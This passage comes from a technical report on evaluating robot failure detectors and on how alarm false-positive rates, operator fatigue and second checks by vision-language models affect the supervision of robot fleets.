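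An alarm that catches every failure at 80 percent of the maximum length and never interrupts a success has a balanced accuracy of 1 but a time-weighted accuracy of (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. An alarm that sounds at the first step of every attempt scores 0.5, as does one that never sounds.

| Task | FIPER | Calibrated clock | Ceiling for any clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.520 |
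| Stacking blocks | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| PushT | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Folding a rope | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The calibrated clock never significantly beat FIPER on this measure, and it was clearly worse on the stacking and rope tasks. This is evidence in FIPER's favour, especially on the rope task, where no clock could score close to it. But on stacking and PushT, a clock set with knowledge of the test lengths would have scored higher, so time-weighting does not completely remove the effect of attempt length.

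Time-weighted accuracy also measures an alarm's timing from the start of the attempt rather than from the mistake. If the robot irretrievably drops an object at step 10 of 100, an alarm at step 30 scores 0.7 although it is too late to help. If the mistake happens at step 80, an alarm at step 75 could prevent it but scores only 0.25. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to mark when each failure begins, as Podolinsky and colleagues did when they counted alarms after the onset as misses.

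### Alarm times and marked failure onsets

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected 1,500 simulated attempts frame by frame, 500 from each of three vision-language-action models. They marked the first moment the robot clearly deviated from the task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. If it recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too. With these labels, a detector can be scored at every step rather than only once per attempt.

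Ma and colleagues' detector first learns from rough signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as successive plans that disagree or actions that are unusually small or large. People then mark when failure begins in the small set of training attempts that the detector is least certain about. *SAFE*, by contrast, learns from labels that treat every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the normal steps at the start. In the two examples that Ma and colleagues show, *SAFE*'s alarms came too early or too late.

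On new tasks with the policy π₀, the better version of FailureSpot separated failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the better version of *SAFE*. With OpenVLA, *SAFE* was slightly ahead, at 0.68 against 0.67. A detector that ranks whole attempts well may still rank individual steps poorly. ActProbe, which uses only the planned movements, ranked whole π₀ attempts slightly better than *SAFE* did (0.70 against 0.68), but its AUROC for individual steps was only 0.55.

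Ma and colleagues also compared alarm times with the marked onsets at 15 nominal false-alarm limits. At the limit with the highest balanced accuracy, the average FailureSpot alarm came before the average onset. This is encouraging, but it can happen even when some alarms are late. If one alarm comes at step 10 for a failure that begins at step 50, and another comes at step 60 for a failure that begins at step 30, the average alarm is at step 35 and the average onset is at step 40, even though the second alarm is 30 steps late. The share of failures flagged before their own onset would be more informative.

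Measuring accuracy at each step still gives an advantage to a clock, meaning a score that only counts steps. Failing steps tend to come late in an attempt, so a clock would probably do better than chance. Ma and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

Whether an alarm is early enough also depends on how the robot responds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved moments from 66 failed attempts and looked for the last one from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success. When the robot just continued, 14 of the failures had such a moment, typically around step 44 of 220. When it first paused, opened its gripper if necessary and drew back, following a scripted recovery, 33 had one, typically around step 64.

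When the robot simply continued, each detector sounded after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. But for the policy in this example, alarms at random times were also too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures. Many alarms can therefore be late because the chance of recovery ends early, so researchers should compare a detector's timing with random alarms on the same attempts.

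### Settings chosen on the test data

A detector has settings such as the smoothing window, the type of threshold and the false-alarm limit. If researchers try many combinations on the test attempts and report the best, part of the reported score is luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true balanced accuracy of 0.75. On a test with 10 successes and 10 failures, the best of the ten would score about 0.90 on average if their errors were independent. With 500 of each, it would score about 0.77. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same attempts and often make the same errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

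Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window and threshold type on the test tasks. To estimate how much this raised its scores, Li and colleagues split the test attempts into two parts, chose the settings on one part and scored them on the other, then swapped the parts. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 0.040, but its balanced accuracy fell by only 0.003. Most of the drop in time-weighted accuracy came from the rope task, which has just 20 test attempts and where it fell by 0.153. On the other four tasks, it fell by about 0.01 on average.

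FIPER's published time-weighted accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the best competing method. The loss of 0.040 is nearly as large as this 0.05 lead, but the lead may shrink by less because the competing methods had the same advantage.

Similar choices affect the false-alarm limit. *Foresight* reports results at the limit with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, and the favourable alarm times for FailureSpot also come from the best of 15 limits. An operator must choose a limit before the robot starts work. Researchers can imitate this by using a separate set of attempts to choose every setting, then running the final test once.

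### Staged and natural failures

Staged failures can also raise a detector's score. Researchers may have a person make a mistake on purpose, edit a recording of a success, or pair such a recording with an instruction that the robot did not follow. Each method can leave traces, such as an abrupt reversal of the arm, that a detector learns to recognise. The detector may then do well on failures staged in the same way but miss failures that weren't staged, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole.

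Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded, and 75 percent of the failures had happened naturally. They gave 13 vision-language models the instruction and recording for each attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The models judged finished attempts, which should be easier than warning of a failure in progress because the outcome is often visible at the end.

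The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. Its score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source. It is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better. Models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on whether two parts were touching. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with connectors and other closely fitting parts.

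The five models built specifically to detect robot failures had mean scores of 0.50 to 0.63, and each did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from. One of them, Guardian, scored 0.85 on edited recordings from its own developers' benchmark, higher than any other model. On the other sources with both successes and failures, it scored between 0.50 and 0.74. The benchmark result alone would therefore greatly overstate how well Guardian would work on a different robot.

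Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.74 over the eight sources with natural failures and 0.81 over four with staged ones. These results do not prove that staged failures are always easier to recognise, because the sources also differ in their robots, tasks and camera positions. Scores in the two groups also overlap, with the model scoring 0.89 on one set of natural failures and 0.67 on one set of deliberate mistakes. The type of task and the visibility of the outcome may account for much of the difference.

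Detectors make mistakes partly because the decisive detail occupies only a small area of the image. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash find that area and then gave it a cropped recording, its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping raised the score on most sources but lowered it on others, and the score on assembly tasks reached only 0.59.

### What a test report must contain

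To estimate how a detector would perform at a particular workplace, a reader needs more than an AUROC. A useful test report contains:

- The numbers of detected failures, missed failures, false alarms and correct silences for each task, at a threshold fixed before the test. With these, a reader can substitute another failure rate and calculate the uncertainty.
- Both the intended false-alarm rate and the measured one. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector modelled on *SAFE* and aimed for 5 percent, it flagged an average of 26.5 percent of new successes.
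- The stopping rule, the time limit and the lengths of successful and failed attempts, together with the score of a clock calibrated in the same way.
- The detector's results among attempts still running at a common step, with the number of successes and failures left at that point.
- The time of each alarm relative to the marked onset of the failure, and the share of failures flagged early enough for the planned response to work.
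- The data used to choose each setting, and the number of alternatives tried.
- The origin of the failures, with separate detection rates for natural and staged ones and for different kinds of mistake.
- The cost of each response, including the time that a false alarm wastes and the time that a correct one saves.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues publish most of the figures needed for the cost calculation, including the failure rate, the average times of true and false alarms, the lengths of the affected attempts and the cost of a reset. Readers can use these figures to redo the calculation for a different failure rate. If a robot fails in 5 percent of attempts, instead of the 13.7 percent in the paper's main example, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate falls from 1.01 to about 0.37 percent, as long as the alarm times, attempt lengths and costs stay the same.

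## Alarm fatigue, operator workload and second checks

An alarm that sounds during a failed attempt counts as a detection in a laboratory test, but in a workplace it prevents a loss only if somebody acts on it. Operators who have answered many false alarms may respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to the alarm as well as on the detector's error rates.

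### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving the robot alone while the alarm is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes how a rational operator would decide on each. In theory, compliance should increase with the alarm's precision, which is the probability that the robot is really failing when the alarm sounds. Failures that the alarm missed on other occasions do not change that probability. Reliance should increase as failures become rarer among silent attempts, regardless of earlier false alarms.

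At a failure rate of 2 percent, 15.5 percent of the example detector's alarms are correct. It raises no alarm on 884 of every 1,000 attempts, and 2 of those 884 fail. A rational operator would treat each alarm as roughly a one-in-six chance of failure and would hardly watch the robot between alarms, because 99.8 percent of attempts without an alarm succeed.

### What false alarms do to people's attention

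Real operators do not separate the two so neatly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials.

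| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that raised an alarm (of 40) | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (in 40 trials without a failure) | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Time to report a failure when the alarm sounded | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, where 0 is guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

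Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to it as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but they followed the target less well because they kept checking the gauge.

False alarms affected both. Students who had many false alarms took four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They accepted 93 percent of true alarms and 35 percent of false ones, and judged the gauge less accurately than students who had no alarm. They also followed the target badly before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with many misses (not a statistically significant difference) and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. Their alarm never missed a failure, and Dixon and colleagues had told them which kind of error to expect, so they could safely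 have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never find out about a miss, so false alarms damage their general trust in the system more. Another is that the alarm interrupted people so often. It sounded in 72 of 80 trials, far more often than a robot alarm with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would. Each group also had only eight students.

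A drone simulation had similar results with far fewer false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, asked 39 student pilots to fly a simulated drone, search for targets on camera and watch gauges for ten system failures. Two groups had alarms that the researchers described as 60 percent reliable. One group's alarm was set to over-warn, and it sounded for nine of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, while the other group's miss-prone alarm sounded for seven failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers also tracked the pilots' eyes.

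| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Over-warning alarm | Miss-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught at high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time at high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until the first look at the gauges at high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges at low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

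Three-quarters of the over-warning alarm's signals were true, compared with 15.5 percent in the robot example. Busy pilots still took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots without an alarm took to notice a failure. They then spent several more seconds checking whether the alarm was right. Between alarms, they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots who had no alarm, so the alarm did not free up their attention.

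At low workload, pilots in all four groups caught every failure, and those with any kind of alarm responded faster than those without one. The harm appeared only when a failure happened during a difficult task, such as inspecting a target on camera. A supervisor who is repairing one robot when another raises an alarm is in much the same position.

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, each imperfect alarm made only one kind of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds when an alarm makes both kinds. Sixty students saw a red or green cue and then looked for the digit 3 in a blurred image. Half the images contained it. Compliance with red cues did not change when the researchers lowered the share of green cues that were correct from 95 to 75 percent. When they lowered the share of red cues that were correct by the same amount, reliance on green cues disappeared,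 although 90 percent of the green cues were still correct.

The students saw a cue in every trial and learned afterwards whether their answer was right, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm once they have any reason to distrust the system. All four groups would have done better by always following the cues.

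### Evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found no difference in how drivers responded to more and less precise alarms, although people should respond more to a better alarm if compliance follows precision. They showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam videos, half of which contained a hazard, and played warning beeps in half of the videos. The beeps were right 80 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for the other. They did not make drivers in either group faster or more accurate at detecting hazards.

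The same kind of beep had helped 46 other drivers in an experiment without false alarms, even though it did not sound for a fifth of the hazards. This could mean that a moderate number of false alarms is enough to make people ignore a warning, and that raising precision from 50 to 80 percent makes no difference. But in the experiment without false alarms, every video contained a hazard, so the drivers always knew that one was coming. In the other experiment, drivers were already right about 93 percent of the time, which left little room for the beeps to help.

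Song and Wolfe also cite driving-simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real danger. Those studies had at most eight false alarms per session, whereas Song and Wolfe's own had at least 20. Wiczorek and colleagues mention an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance, but compliance fell only after precision had dropped a long way.

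In the best-known counterexample, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and others examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses during ordinary work. About 45 percent of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers follow the traffic continuously, so they can judge an alert quickly. A person in charge of 20 robots cannot follow each one this closely, and is probably more like the busy drone pilot.

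None of these experiments measured how people supervise robots that run learned policies. Most participants were students in short sessions, the tasks involved gauges, digits or driving videos, and failures were often as common as normal trials. We don't know how people respond over months to an alarm that is right 15 percent of the time. Based on these experiments, frequent false alarms will probably slow operators down and take up their attention, but the results can't be used to estimate how often operators of a robot fleet will respond to alarms.

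### Alarms per hour in a fleet of 20 robots

Suppose one control room supervises 20 robots, each making 60 attempts an hour, and 2 percent of attempts fail. That is 1,200 attempts and 24 failures an hour. The table compares the example detector with a perfect one.

| | Example detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per hour | 21.6 | 24 |
| False alarms per hour | 117.6 | 0 |
| All alarms per hour | 139 | 24 |
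| Average time between alarms | 26 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Staff needed at 2 minutes per alarm | 4.6 people | 0.8 people |

One operator who takes 2 minutes per alarm can answer 30 an hour. The example detector raises that many alarms in about 259 attempts, which is the normal hourly output of four robots. The other 16 robots would have to wait, or their alarms would go unanswered.

Even the perfect detector keeps one person busy for 48 minutes of every hour. Alarms arrive irregularly, so some will sound while the operator is dealing with another. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 2 minutes to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of 4 minutes. The wait is longer if one cause, such as a change in the lighting, sets off several alarms at once.

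The process industries have had to deal with too many alarms for decades. Their main guides are the standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a British users' association guide now in its 2024 edition, *Alarm Systems*. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, both set the long-term manageable maximum for one operator at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes a stricter EEMUA 191 target of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, in which alarms come faster than the operator can effectively manage.

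The example detector would produce 23 alarms every ten minutes, more than twice the flood level, throughout the shift. The perfect detector would produce four, which is twice the long-term maximum. Within that maximum of 12 alarms an hour, one operator could supervise ten robots with the perfect detector but fewer than two with the example detector. The operator could supervise all 20 robots without missed failures only if the failure rate were 1 percent or lower, even with the perfect detector.

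These limits are only a starting point for robots, because they come mainly from the experience of the companies that helped write the guides. A chemical plant alarm can take a long time to diagnose, while an operator may need only a glance at a camera to see that a robot is still holding its object. A robotics company should measure how long its operators take to answer alarms and how much they slow down as alarms become more frequent.

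In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues had 39 participants watch videos from four or nine mobile robots and report faults without an alarm. At intervals, the participants also had to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot or copy out a message to a colleague. They reported a smaller share of faults with nine robots than with four. These interruptions did not clearly change that share, but they made the work feel more demanding, especially when participants had to copy out messages, which were unrelated to the robots.

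Interruptions may still harm detection. Dahiya and colleagues excluded the time participants spent on interruptions from response times, but a real robot could keep failing during an interruption. Participants also monitored the robots for only two minutes under each condition, and each robot had a fault about 30 percent of the time, so faults were much easier to expect than in a workplace.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a study of remote monitoring, 24 participants watched recorded trips by three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles. Each vehicle got into a situation that might require help about once every ten minutes, so nine vehicles produced such situations at a rate of about 54 an hour. That rate is well above the industrial limit, but each trial lasted only 15 minutes. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether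 or not it needed help. If people supervise robots in the same way, they will sometimes intervene out of impatience, even without an alarm.

### How ignored alarms change the best threshold

The cost calculations earlier in the report assumed that somebody acts on every alarm. If operators act on only some of them, the detection rate that matters is

effective detection rate = detection rate × chance that the operator responds in time.

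Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also adds false alarms, which may make operators less likely to respond. In the drone simulation, the alarm prone to false warnings sounded for nine failures and the miss-prone alarm for seven, but busy pilots caught fewer failures with the first alarm (42 percent) than with the second (58 percent).

The response rates in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for robot supervisors. The example uses the two detector settings from the cost section and 1,000 attempts, 20 of which fail. An alarm calls a person but does not stop the robot. The example assumes that operators respond to 60 percent of alarms at the sensitive setting A, where 15.5 percent of alarms are true, and to 95 percent at setting B, where 55 percent are true. Each missed failure wastes 40 minutes, and each needless response wastes 2 minutes.

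| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Assumed response rate | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Effective detection rate | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Failures caught (of 20) | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Cost if operators answer every alarm | 276 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Cost at the assumed response rates | 486 minutes | 363 minutes |

Setting A is cheaper than B if operators answer every alarm, but at the assumed response rates it catches fewer failures and costs a third more. If operators answer 95 percent of B's alarms, A is cheaper only if they answer more than about 83 percent of A's. An operator who knows the response rate at the current threshold can make the same comparison before lowering the threshold. Going from B to A raises the detection rate by half, so A catches more failures than B only if the response rate falls by less than a third.

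The calculation treats true and false alarms as equally likely to get a response. That is too pessimistic if operators can usually tell them apart with a quick look, as the students did when they accepted 93 percent of true alarms and only 35 percent of false ones. The calculation also omits the attention that operators give to robots that have raised no alarm once they distrust the alarm system, which would be a further disadvantage of setting A.

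If the alarm stops the robot automatically, an unanswered alarm does not let the failure happen, but the robot stands idle until someone comes. The example then applies to operators who restart the robot without checking it. A restart within a second or two of the alarm is a sign that the operator did not check, and a control system can easily log the time between the two.

### Requiring several high scores in a row

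Waiting for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm works better when accidental threshold crossings are short. If frames were independent and 1 percent of healthy frames scored above the threshold, the chance of three given healthy frames in a row all doing so would be one in a million. But neighbouring frames usually have similar scores. If a score above the threshold has an 80 percent chance of staying there in the next frame, 64 percent of accidental crossings last at least three frames, and waiting for three high scores removes only the other 36 percent.

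The operator should recalibrate the threshold after adding such a rule. With a three-frame rule, the operator should record the highest level that the score stayed at or above for three frames in a row in each successful attempt, not its peak. If the scores in one attempt are 2, 9, 3, 5, 6, 5 and 2, the peak is 9, but the recorded value is 5 because of the frames scoring 5, 6 and 5. Calibrating on these lower values gives a lower threshold for the same false-alarm limit. The rule then leaves the false-alarm rate at its limit but may catch more failures, especially those that raise the score moderately for a long time. It will miss more failures that cause only a short spike, such as a quick slip of the gripper.

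*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a monitor that uses a three-frame rule. In a simulated test with the policy π₀.₅, the monitor caught 99 percent of failures and flagged 3 percent of successes. These rates reflect the whole monitor, not just the rule. If 2 percent of attempts failed, the fleet of 20 robots would produce 59 alarms an hour, and 40 percent of them would be real failures. On a physical robot that placed a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the same monitor flagged 13 percent of successes and was much worse at telling successes from failures.

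### A second automatic check

A slower, more thorough program can also check each alarm before a person sees it. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret describe such a system, called FIDeL, in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. A fast detector compares the camera image with recordings of successful demonstrations and gives a warning when enough parts of the image look unusual. Because many unusual sights are harmless, such as a person walking past in the background, a vision-language model then checks each warning. It receives a description of the task, the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, and a heatmap of the suspicious area, and decides whether the robot is failing or can continue.

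With this filter, FIDeL recognised 85.8 percent of failures and raised no alarm on 74.8 percent of normal observations. The filter removed many false alarms caused by harmless changes, but also made FIDeL miss a few more failures. These percentages refer to single observations, and false alarms add up over an attempt, so an operator would need a further rule, such as waiting for several alarms in a row, before stopping the robot.

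A second check can remove many false alarms. The example detector raises 18 true and 98 false alarms in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the check correctly identifies 90 percent of failures and 80 percent of successes on an ordinary mix of attempts. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it is equally accurate on the attempts the detector flags. It then keeps 16.2 true alarms and 19.6 false ones, which raises precision from 15.5 to about 45 percent.

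But when the detector mistakes a success for a failure, the check may well do the same. The last column of the table shows the results if the check clears only 40 percent of the flagged successes, although it clears 80 percent of successes in general.

| | No second check | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| False alarms | 98 | 19.6 | 58.8 |
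| Precision | 15.5% | 45% | 22% |
| Alarms per hour from 20 robots | 139 | 43 | 90 |
| Cost per 1,000 attempts, if operators answer every alarm | 276 minutes | 191 minutes | 270 minutes |

The check saves 85 minutes per 1,000 attempts when errors are independent, even though it discards a tenth of the true alarms, but only 6 minutes when errors are shared. In both cases, the fleet still produces several times the recommended 12 alarms an hour.

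Both programs are likely to make the same errors when they use the same cameras, because glare or a hidden gripper affects both. Some attempts are also hard for any observer to judge. A robot that drops an object and picks it up again looks for a while like one that is failing. In FIDeL, the programs are linked more directly, because the fast detector chooses the demonstration image and draws the heatmap. If the detector matches the current moment to the wrong stage of the task, the vision-language model compares the scene with the wrong picture, and the heatmap highlights the area that caused the false alarm.

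A check based on a different kind of measurement, such as the force on the gripper or the weight of the finished box, is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. The same reasoning applies to FIPER's rule that two different scores must both cross their thresholds. To measure how much a check helps, the operator should test it on the detector's own true and false alarms, because the check's accuracy on ordinary attempts can be misleading.

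### Telling operators how likely a failure is

An alarm can also show how likely a failure is, so the operator can decide which alarm to answer first. Settings A and B can serve as two levels of the same alarm. In 1,000 attempts, about 22 score above the stricter threshold, and 12 of these fail. Another 94 score between the two thresholds, and 6 of these fail.

| Level | Alarms per 1,000 attempts | Share that are true | Alarms per hour from 20 robots |
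|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the stricter threshold) | 21.8 | 55% | 26 |
| Amber (between the thresholds) | 94.2 | 6.4% | 113 |

Without levels, every alarm has a 15.5 percent chance of being true. With them, the operator can answer red alarms at once and look at amber ones when there is time. With the costs used earlier, an amber alarm is still worth answering, because its 6.4 percent chance of being true is above the break-even point of 4.8 percent. Amber alarms should probably be silent, though, because 113 extra sounds an hour would bring back the original problem.

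Bogg and Birrell's study contains some evidence on graded displays. A coloured border around each video was green while the vehicle was moving, amber when it had stopped but would probably continue, and red when it might be stuck. Amber normally appeared after ten seconds at a standstill. In events where the researchers left out amber, participants intervened more often, both when help was needed and when it was not. The researchers had expected them to overlook vehicles that needed help.

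The amber border apparently reassured people that the vehicle had registered the delay, which prevented needless interventions but also some necessary ones. A middle level can therefore make operators too relaxed about real failures, and designers should test for this before using one. Participants paid most attention to written messages. They intervened 92 percent of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it did not.

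A simpler measure is to tell operators in advance how often the alarm is wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). Their 70 participants searched sonar images for mines with help from an automatic detector. At one setting, the detector flagged 12 percent of images without a mine and missed 22 percent of the mines. At the other, it flagged 24 percent and missed 10 percent. The researchers told only half of the participants the false-alarm rate.

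Participants who knew the rate trusted the detector more and were about equally willing to report a mine at both settings. The others reported mines more readily when the detector gave more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not make participants better at finding mines. At the setting with more false alarms, they were slightly less accurate with the detector than without it. The detector's precision was about 80 percent or more at both settings, so the study can't show how people would react to learning that five out of six alarms are false.

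Feedback on individual decisions may work better. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones with an aid that was right either 90 or 70 percent of the time. The better aid was more accurate than the students, but they did not follow it enough. Students who learned after each decision whether they had been right followed it more, trusted it more and made better decisions. Feedback did not stop students from following the worse aid, which was less accurate than they were. Feedback can therefore help operators make better use of an alarm only if the alarm is accurate.

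### Learning when to ask for help

All the methods above start from the probability of failure. A robot can also learn to ask for help only when help is likely to make a difference. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained such a system for a robot that explores unfamiliar terrain. The system learned from 134 recorded simulated missions, in which a person could set a new waypoint when the robot got stuck. The training rewarded requests that led to progress and penalised requests if the robot then moved on without help. The system also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

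Twenty participants then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules raised an alert when, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, the learned system determined when to raise an alert.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
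|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned system produced fewer alerts, and more of them were useful. Participants explored more ground with it and found the work less demanding than in either of the other sessions. Their trust in the robot did not differ clearly between the sessions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed rules are easier to understand, because people can see for themselves that the robot has stopped.

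Even the learned system produced more than ten alerts in ten minutes from a single robot, which would count as an alarm flood in a chemical plant. Yet participants reported a lower workload than without alerts, because they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. The industrial limits may therefore be too strict for short sessions and problems that one click can solve. It is unclear whether people could keep up that pace for a whole shift with 20 robots.

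The robot in this study used a conventional navigation system, not a learned manipulation policy, and its progress was easy to measure as newly explored area. Progress is harder to measure for a robot arm, which can move steadily towards the wrong object. To train a similar system for an arm, a company would need records of what happened in comparable situations when people helped and when they didn't. It could collect these by leaving a random share of low-risk alarms unanswered.
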